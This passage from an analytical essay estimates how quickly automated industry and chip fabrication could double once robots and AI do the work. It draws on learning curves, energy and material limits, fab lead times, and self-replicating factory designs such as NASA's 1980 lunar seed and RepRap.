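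Binder also leaves out the time orders spend in a backlog. A transformer, for example, takes about three months to manufacture, but customers wait years for one because of the backlog. Leaving out this wait is right for an economy that already has enough transformer plants, but the backlogs would delay the first wave of growth.

### From a year to weeks

Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to speed up as manufacturers gain experience. In many industries, cost falls by the same fraction each time production doubles, a pattern called a learning curve. They argue that if robots cost half as much to make, the same number of robots can make new ones twice as fast.

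They collect estimates of how many doublings of production it takes to halve the cost:

| Sector | Doublings needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|
| Chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 |
| Robots | 1 |
| Hardware | 1–2.5 |
| Chemicals | 1–10 |
| Energy | 2–10 |
| Agriculture | 2–10 |
| Whole economy | 3 |

The robot figure comes from the investment firm ARK, which doesn't publish its data. Scientific American's *AI’s Power Needs Will Destroy the Renewable Energy Revolution* reports that the price of solar panels falls about 20 percent with each doubling of installed capacity, which halves the price in about three doublings.

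Davidson and Hadshar then ask how many times the number of robots could double before Earth runs out of energy for them. Manufacturers have made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots so far. Five percent of the sunlight that reaches Earth could power 10^14 robots at 100 watts each. That is a billionfold increase, or about 30 doublings.

The middle column of the next table applies their method, starting from a one-year doubling time. The right-hand column applies it to nine doublings.

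| Doublings needed to halve the cost | Doubling time after 30 doublings | Doubling time after 9 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 seconds | 17 hours |
| 3 | 9 hours | 6.5 weeks |
| 5 | 6 days | 3.4 months |
| 10 | 6.5 weeks | 6.4 months |

No factory could double in 0.03 seconds, so the method must fail at some point. Thirty doublings is also far too many for most of what robots would need, because power plants, mines and steel mills, unlike humanoid robots, already exist on a large scale. The world uses about 18 terawatts of energy, and 5 percent of the sunlight reaching Earth is only about 550 times that, or nine doublings. Nine doublings would shorten the doubling time to about six weeks at the learning rate of the whole economy, or to six months at the slowest rates for energy and chemicals.

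The slowest rates matter most, because robots can't multiply faster than the supply of their hardest-to-make input. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that an input with a worse learning curve and no good substitute could slow overall growth.

Past learning may also have saved labor rather than capital. When a factory replaces fifty workers with machines, its costs can fall even though it now uses more capital per ton of output. Binder finds that the maximum rate at which the US economy could grow if labor were free has more than halved since 1947, despite seventy years of falling costs. In an automated economy, learning would have to save capital instead. Owners would have good reason to pursue this once labor was cheap, but the learning curves in the table don't measure how fast they would succeed.

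Davidson and Hadshar also use biology to estimate how fast automated industry could grow at most. Fruit-fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, which they take as evidence that machines complex enough to have brains could reproduce in days or weeks. They use animals rather than bacteria, some of which double in hours, because bacteria may be too simple to build complicated machines.

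But a fly or a rat grows by eating food that other organisms have made. It doesn't have to build a farm or a power grid for its young, and it can't make a computer chip. Algae are more self-sufficient, since they grow from sunlight and simple chemicals. Binder notes that the fastest can double every couple of hours, but that they can't generate electricity or carry energy over long distances. Biology shows that matter can copy itself very quickly, which gives some support to the stage of very small machines, but it isn't evidence that factories could do the same.

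Size may explain part of the difference. A reader of *The AI industrial explosion* estimates that an industry built at one-fifth of normal scale could double in about five weeks, because many processes run faster in smaller machines, but says ovens and electric motors are exceptions. Chip plants probably would be too, because the circuits they print are already tiny and the time is spent making them accurately.

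### Energy, heat and materials

Energy could keep the doubling time of automated industry at several months or more, even if nothing else limited growth. A utility-scale silicon solar panel takes about a year to generate as much energy as its manufacture used. If an economy ran only on such panels and used all their output to make more, it could grow at a continuously compounded rate of no more than about 100% a year, doubling every eight months. Factories, people and existing equipment also need energy, so actual growth would be slower.

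Binder replies that panels could be far lighter. Most of a silicon panel's mass is there to protect it for 25 years, but an economy that doubles every few months could use panels that last only one year. He sketches a system of perovskite solar cells on thin plastic film, iron-air batteries and power lines 1,000 kilometers long. In about 10 days, this system would generate as much energy as it took to build. With factories and processing delays included, he calculates that it could double in about 16 days.

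This design exists only on paper. Nobody makes these cells on a large scale, and the battery relies on a catalyst that has worked for hundreds of hours, not a year. The design does show that the limit on energy payback comes more from present panels than from physics. Binder thinks chips, robots and vehicles might take longer to double than power, because their supply chains are longer and harder to analyze.

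Fuel and minerals would slow growth without stopping it. Binder estimates that making copper, nickel, lead and zinc would take two to three times as much mining capital over the first several doublings. Together with smaller increases for other ores, this would lower the growth rate by about 0.02 a year. Oil is a bigger problem, since building an economy four times larger would use up most of the reserves. An economy that ran entirely on electricity would take about 17 months to double with nuclear power and 18 with solar panels and four-hour batteries, compared with 11 for one that used fossil fuels. When a reader objected that four hours of storage isn't enough, Binder agreed. The same reader had calculated that getting today's supply of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the entire economy produces. Manufacturers would use less of both metals as prices rose, but electronics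 need some gold.

*On the thermodynamic limits to AI-powered economic growth* (2025) argues that explosive growth is impossible because people use more energy overall when machines become more efficient, and because faster production uses up more material. All the energy industry uses also ends up as heat. Energy from fusion or fossil fuels adds to the heat Earth receives from the sun, while solar panels mostly redirect heat that would have arrived anyway.

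This is a good argument that growth will eventually reach a limit, but a weak argument against fast growth while industry is small. Present energy use equals about 0.01 percent of the sunlight reaching Earth. If it doubled every year, it would reach 5 percent in nine years, and all the growth that Davidson and Hadshar discuss could happen in that time.

### The chip-production loop

More robots lead to more digital minds only if some of the robots make chips. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes two ways AI could increase the supply of computing power. In the chip-technology loop, AI systems design better chips, which can then run more or better AI systems. In the chip-production loop, AI systems and robots mine the materials for more fabs, then build and run the fabs, and the extra chips power more AI workers.

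Better chip designs add computing power sooner than new fabs, which take years. Chip makers need months to bring a new technology into their existing plants, and many more months to produce a useful number of chips. Forethought estimates that the current type of chip could improve about a hundredfold, which would allow six or seven doublings of computing power with no new fabs. Production could grow about 100,000-fold on the energy available on Earth. Expanding the 44 gigawatts of AI data centers in late 2026 by that factor would use about 2 percent of the sunlight that reaches the planet.

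Forethought estimates an 80 percent chance that the chip-production loop would accelerate on its own once machines do all the work. Twice as many robots could build twice as many robots and fabs, so any improvement in robot design would make each doubling faster than the last. The estimate is a rough judgment that excludes regulation and war, and it doesn't cover how fast the loop would start. If the first doubling took three years, the loop could accelerate and still be slower than today's growth for several years. In Forethought's gradual scenario, AI progress starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and only later doubles every few months or faster.

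In the comments on *The AI industrial explosion*, readers argued about whether advanced chips would hold back the whole economy. One thought it "super plausible" that they would, perhaps after several doublings, because even enormous spending might not quickly expand such a complex industry. Binder replied that chip making needs only a small share of all capital, and that an economy can make up for long lead times by building more plants at once. Another reader suggested that production of older kinds of chips might be easy to expand even if extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography wasn't.

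Binder's reply works for an economy that has already reached a steady mix of industries. But his tables put advanced AI chips in the same industry as much simpler ones, and he concedes that a bottleneck could be hidden inside a larger industry. An input that accounts for a small share of capital could still limit growth if it is as hard to make as a lithography mirror, which fewer than a thousand people can make. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, since everyone else could move to that task. This argument is much less convincing for mirror making, because it takes rare skill.

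### What automation could cut from a fab's lead time

The table separates the delays that more workers and machines could shorten from those that depend on the process itself.

| Stage | Present time | What automation could shorten | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant and clean room | most of the two to three years a fab takes | permits, labor shortages, idle nights and weekends | concrete must harden |
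| EUV machine | about 15 weeks to build, then months to rebuild and test at the fab | order backlogs, scarce skills, part of the testing | precise polishing, measuring and alignment |
| Start-up of the fab | about a year at TSMC's second Arizona plant | installation, slow diagnosis of faults | engineers must wait for test wafers |
| Making a wafer | about 90 days | waiting for a free machine | processing time in each step |
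| Packaging and testing | about 8 weeks | waiting and transport | bonding and test time |

Binder assumes that AI would eliminate regulatory delays, shorten the start-up of heavy industrial plants about threefold, and cut the time to make a wafer from 90 days to 30. He also says that physics limits how quickly a new fab can raise the share of its chips that work. The factor of three is therefore a guess about how much of today's delay is avoidable. Making a wafer in 30 days would be possible only if machines work on it for no more than 30 of the current 90 days.

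Faster wafer processing could also shorten a fab's start-up. If engineers need six rounds of corrections before a new process works, and each round has to wait for finished wafers, the corrections take 18 months at 90 days a round and 6 months at 30 days a round. AI systems could also reduce the number of rounds by testing many changes in parallel or copying a process that already works at another fab.

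Some of these savings have drawbacks. For example, a fab can shorten the time wafers wait for machines by buying more machines, but each machine then stands idle more often. This lowers *L* in the delay formula, but it also lowers *a*, because the same capital makes fewer chips.

As a rough estimate, if automation cut a fab's average delay from two years to eight months, the doubling time would fall from 30 months to 22 at the average productivity of US manufacturing. If the same capital also produced twice as much, the doubling time would fall to about 13 months. Fabs may differ a lot from the average factory, and the calculation assumes that suppliers of lithography machines can keep up.

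Even a doubling time of about a year wouldn't make computing power grow faster than it does now. Binder's model, with round-the-clock staffing and delays but no consumption, gives a doubling time of 14 months. If wafer production doubled at that rate and computing power per wafer improved 1.3x a year, new computing capacity would grow about 2.3x a year, compared with 2.5x now. But today's growth depends partly on diverting wafers from phones and computers. Once there are no more to divert, capacity would grow only about 1.7x a year at the chip industry's planned rate of expansion, so automation would mostly keep growth from slowing. If the economy reinvested only half its output and doubled every 20 months, capacity would grow about 2x a year.

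## Designs and experiments in machine self-replication

A doubling time of about a year for automated industry applies to a whole economy in which thousands of kinds of factories supply one another. Engineers have also designed single factories and single machines that would build copies of themselves. These designs show what a self-copying system must contain and how much harder it is to build one that also makes computer chips.

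### Using the instructions twice

In the 1940s von Neumann, whose growth model gave the doubling times above, asked how a machine could reproduce. A well-known objection was that a machine needs a description of itself to make a copy, but the description is part of the machine, so it must contain a description of itself, which must contain another, and so on forever.

Von Neumann's answer was to use the description in two ways. His machine has a builder, which makes whatever a description tells it to, a copier, which duplicates descriptions without interpreting them, and a controller. Reproduction then takes three steps:

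1. The builder reads the description of all three parts and makes a second set.
2. The copier duplicates the description.
3. The controller puts the duplicate into the new machine and switches it on.

The copier treats the description as a string of symbols, so the description doesn't have to contain a description of itself. Living cells similarly read their DNA to make proteins and copy it separately for their offspring.

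*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes two versions of von Neumann's self-replicating machine. One moves through a "sea" of spare parts, picking up and testing parts until it finds the right one. Von Neumann only sketched this version. The other is a pattern on an endless grid of squares. Each square is in one of 29 states and changes according to its own state and those of its four neighbors. Von Neumann proved that a pattern on this grid could build a copy of itself. A 1955 estimate put the smallest such pattern at about 100,000 squares, with a million bits of instructions.

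The proof removes the logical objection, but as Hein and Baxter note in *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (2018), building a real machine has been much harder. The proof also doesn't show how fast a real machine could replicate. A square on the grid changes state without using energy or materials, and the sea of parts already contains finished motors. Freitas and Gilbreath give the extreme example of a row of robots that are complete except for a fuse. The first robot plugs a fuse into its neighbor and has "reproduced" within seconds. A replication time therefore means little without a list of what the machine was given.

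### NASA's factory on the Moon

In the summer of 1980, a NASA team designed a factory that would use lunar soil as its raw material. A spacecraft would land a 100-ton "seed" on the Moon, and robots would unpack the equipment and build more of it.

| Part of the seed | Estimated mass (tons) |
|---|---|
| Paving and mining robots | 16 |
| Chemical plant, to extract elements from soil | 15–76 |
| Parts fabrication | 0.1–20 |
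| Assembly, storage, transport and repair | 6–7 |
| Computer and navigation beacons | 3 |
| Solar roof | 22 |
| Total | 63–146 |

The factory would run on about 1.7 megawatts and copy itself in a year. The team assumed the one-year copying time, then estimated how much equipment the factory would need to make 100 tons of its own parts in that time. The estimated equipment weights fall on both sides of 100 tons, which the team took as tentative evidence that the design could work. At an output of 100 tons a year, the lightest version, at 63 tons, would copy itself in under eight months, and the heaviest would take about 17 months.

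These are working months, and the team's growth table counts two calendar years for every working year, probably because a solar-powered factory stops during the long lunar night. With simple doubling, output would reach about 51,000 tons a year after 20 calendar years. The report's boldest claim is that output could reach a million tons a year after "just 10 years", meaning 10 working years, or 20 calendar years. This assumes that all existing units help build each new one, so that output grows 2.7x per working year and doubles every 17 calendar months. That doubling time is close to the estimates for automated industry on Earth, but the agreement isn't independent evidence, because the team chose the replication time.

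Even slow self-replication would let a plant finish a large job sooner than it could without replicating. Freitas and Merkle's *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), a survey of the field, cites a NASA working group's calculation that a 100-ton lunar plant would need 6,000 years to make a million tons of solar cells. If the plant first doubled itself 13 times, the enlarged system could make them in under a year.

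Electronics are the weakest part of the design. The team planned to make them on the Moon and listed 3 tons of equipment for the job. It seems to have left that equipment out of the total, since the low estimate for the entire fabrication sector is only 137 kilograms. Three tons is also far too little for making modern AI chips, because a single EUV lithography machine weighs more than the whole seed.

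The team didn't need such chips. The seed's computers would have about 34 gigabytes of memory, while one Nvidia B300 chip has 288. If the factory and its memory both grew a thousandfold, it would have 34 terabytes, about as much as 120 B300s.

### Closure and the last few percent

The share of its own needs that a system can meet is called its closure. Freitas and Zachary (1981) divide closure into three kinds:

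- Matter closure means that the system can obtain every material and make every part.
- Energy closure means that it can power all the work.
- Information closure means that it can direct the work without outside control.

*Are self replicating machines feasible* adds that a fully closed system must also make every tool used to make its parts. By that standard, even the Terafab complex in Texas is far from closed, since it will buy its lithography machines from ASML.

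The NASA team argued that there must be a closed set of machines, meaning one that can make all of its own parts. All machines together contain a finite number of kinds of parts, and making them takes a finite number of operations, so a finite set of machines can do it. This is true, but it doesn't show that the set is small enough to land on the Moon, since the world economy is also a closed set. Freitas and Zachary admit that nobody knows how small a self-supplying machine economy could be.

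They could calculate closure for chemical elements. A factory designed around 18 elements would have to process 45 kilograms of lunar soil for each kilogram of new factory. One that used the same 84 elements as American industry would need almost 3,000 kilograms. In either case, 2 to 14 kilograms of soil would supply more than 90 percent of the material, so most of the soil would be processed to get the rest. Freitas and Zachary suggest importing 5 to 10 percent of the factory's mass as "vitamin parts", such as microelectronics and ball bearings, which are light but hard to make.

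Imports work well only while supply keeps up with demand. Suppose a set of factories could double its output every year, but 5 percent of each new factory's mass must be imported. Suppliers can deliver 50 tons in the first year and expand by 30 percent a year, about as fast as lithography capacity is growing.

| Year | New factories wanted (tons) | Imports needed (tons) | Imports available (tons) | New factories possible (tons) |
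|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5 | 50 | 100 |
| 4 | 800 | 40 | 110 | 800 |
| 6 | 3,200 | 160 | 186 | 3,200 |
| 7 | 6,400 | 320 | 241 | 4,800 |
| 8 | 12,800 | 640 | 314 | 6,300 |
| 10 | 51,200 | 2,560 | 530 | 10,600 |

Imports don't limit growth for the first six years. From the seventh year on, yearly additions can't grow by more than 1.3x a year, even though the factories can make 95 percent of what they need. Cutting the imported share from 5 percent to 1 percent would delay the limit by about four years but leave the later growth rate unchanged.

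Designs with high closure still need a lot of imports. The National Space Society describes a space factory that would make 100,000 tons of power-satellite parts a year, using lunar material for about 90 percent of the finished satellites. It would need about 7,800 tons a year from Earth. If the factory doubled in size ten times and needed imports at the same rate, it would need about 8 million tons a year.

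When the goal is to run digital minds, chips are the main product as well as an input. A robot economy that imported its chips could build many data-center buildings and power plants, but it would have few chips to put in the data centers.

### Designs that import their chips

Later designers have mostly started with imported chips. *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) proposes first landing only about 8 tons of equipment, too little to copy itself. This equipment would instead make a second generation of cruder machines, 2.5 times as heavy because the local alloys are poor. Each generation would then make a better one, roughly every two years. Operators on Earth would control the robots until the robots could work alone.

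After six generations, the lunar industry would weigh between 156 and 40,000 tons, depending on how fast it worked, and would have required 12 to 41 tons from Earth. The result depends heavily on the speed of the 3D printers. Metzger and colleagues assume about half a kilogram of parts an hour, while commercial machines managed 0.10 to 0.15 kilograms. At the slower speed, one generation could take ten years. The team suggests casting most parts in printed molds to speed up production. Metzger's *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) later called the model idealized.

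The plan reaches full closure because robots build lithography machines in the fourth generation and the fifth generation makes its own chips. If the industry never made its own chips, the mass of chips and other electronics launched from Earth would grow exponentially with it, and Metzger and colleagues think even the chips alone would become too expensive within a few decades. They offer little evidence that robots could make chips, but they expect that after a couple of decades of progress, robots will build lithography machines "as easily as human workers build them on Earth". These machines are hard to build even on Earth, as ASML's small output shows. The first lunar chips would also have fewer transistors in the same area than chips from Earth, which might be fine for a mining robot but not for running large AI models.

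Borgue and Hein (2020), in *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, proposed a 70-kilogram spacecraft that would mine asteroids and print copies of its mechanical parts, which make up about 70 percent of its mass. Instead of making chips, it would carry kits from Earth containing the computers, sensors, solar cells and optics for its copies. With 20 kits, it could make at most 20 copies, however fast its printer worked.

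Even at 70 percent, replication saves little mass, because nearly everything the probe copies is its own mining and printing equipment. A probe without that equipment would weigh 25 kilograms, and each copy still needs 23 kilograms of parts from Earth. Borgue and Hein calculate that replication would save on launch costs only after about 17 copies, or after seven at 75 percent closure.

| Design | Mass sent from Earth | Time to make a copy | Source of chips |
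|---|---|---|---|
| NASA team | 100 tons | one working year, assumed | made on the Moon, or imported as "vitamins" |
| Metzger and colleagues | 12–41 tons in total | two years per generation | imported, then made from the fifth generation |
| Borgue and Hein | 70 kilograms plus kits | no estimate | always imported |

Borgue and Hein named the limited ability of AI as one of the main obstacles, since nobody could automate a large factory far from Earth. AI has improved a lot since 2020, which makes information closure look much more achievable. Matter closure, the kind that chip production depends on most, has not improved comparably.

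### Building with molecules

The most ambitious proposal is atomically precise manufacturing, which means building products by putting molecules in exact positions. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer Eric Drexler imagined molecular machines that could build this way and make more molecular machines. If this worked, a small device might make computers from simple chemicals, without lithography or today's chip plants.

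Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, objected that the "fingers" of a molecular assembler would be too fat to fit where they need to work and too sticky to let go of the atoms. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that enzymes and ribosomes (the parts of cells that make proteins) already assemble molecules precisely. Smalley answered that these biological molecules need water and can't make materials such as silicon or steel.

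Nobody has built the general-purpose assembler that Drexler described, and Metzger and colleagues left nanotechnology out of their plan because the kind they would need doesn't exist. Such an assembler could change the growth of hardware more than any other design here, but there is no working machine from which to estimate its replication time.

Freitas and Merkle's survey covers one way to simplify the machines, a broadcast architecture, in which they would take instructions from an external computer so that each copy wouldn't have to carry the whole program. That lowers the information closure they need, but each machine would still have to make all of its own moving parts.

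### What people have built

All working replicators have started with parts that were already complex. In the 1950s the geneticist Lionel Penrose made blocks that hooked together into copies of a starting pair when he shook them.

In 2005 a team at Cornell University demonstrated a robot made of four identical cubes, which built a second robot in about two and a half minutes. Each cube came with its own motor and electronics, and people placed new cubes where the robot could reach them. The experiment showed that a robot can assemble a working copy of itself, but the assembly time has almost nothing to do with how long it takes to make a motor or a chip.

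RepRap, a project that Adrian Bowyer started in Britain in 2005, develops 3D printers that make some of their own parts from plastic filament. Hanson's figure of half the components in three days is based on printers of this kind. The printed half is plastic. Users buy the motors, metal rods and electronics, then assemble the printer by hand.

Xenobots, tiny clusters of living frog cells, have also copied themselves in the laboratory. They push loose cells into piles, and some of the piles become new xenobots. The experimenters supply the loose cells, so the xenobots do not have to grow them, which is the difficult part.

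The NASA team had proposed a sequence of tests that would remove this help in stages. A robot would first build a copy from finished parts, and the copy would have to build another. Later systems would get only metal bars and sheets, and the last would get only ore and soil. The Cornell robot belongs near the start of that sequence. RepRap makes parts from raw plastic, but it can't assemble them.

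### Factories without people

Ordinary industry has come closer to automatic production than these experiments have, though with a different aim. In the 1970s a Japanese government study planned a metalworking factory where 10 people would do the work of about 750 and make 2,000 kinds of parts. Freitas and Zachary report that its goals explicitly included "self-reproduction".

They also describe a plant that the Japanese company FANUC announced in 1980, in which robots would make other robots. It would start with 100 supervisors and $70 million of output a year, and grow to 200 people and $300 million in five years. Although the plant would need less than a tenth of the usual workforce, its planned output would double only about every two and a half years, so replacing most of the workers didn't by itself make growth fast.

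In 2026 some factories, known as "dark" factories, run around the clock with nobody on the floor. Bowman (2026), in *Factories Minus People*, writes that they make sense for a limited number of operations, and Azumuta, a factory-software company, calls them rare. Gray, in *shining a light on the lack of fully automated dark factories*, explains that most plants described this way are only partly automated, with skilled workers overseeing each shift. Nieves (2026), in *The 'Dark Factory' Myth*, complains that headlines about such plants oversimplify.

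Some of these companies sell products for factories that still have workers, so they have a reason to stress the human role. But Siemens' *lights out factory*, which promotes software for running automated plants, makes a similar distinction. It describes unmanned production as easy for one standard product on a fixed schedule and harder when there are many variants. People can monitor from elsewhere and step in when something goes wrong. Parsec's *Why Even the Most Automated Factories Still Need the Human Touch* says work such as food-safety testing and urgent product recalls still benefits from human judgment.

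Chip plants are already among the most automated factories. Hoists on ceiling rails carry sealed boxes of wafers between machines, and software routes each box. People still install and repair the machines and work out why chips fail, so automating wafer transport further would save little of the two to three years it takes to build a plant.

A self-replicating chip industry would also have to automate the factories that make its chipmaking machines, and present methods suit those factories poorly. A fully automated "dark" factory works best when it makes the same thing repeatedly. ASML makes only a few dozen EUV machines a year, and its engineers have to rebuild and test each one at the customer's plant.
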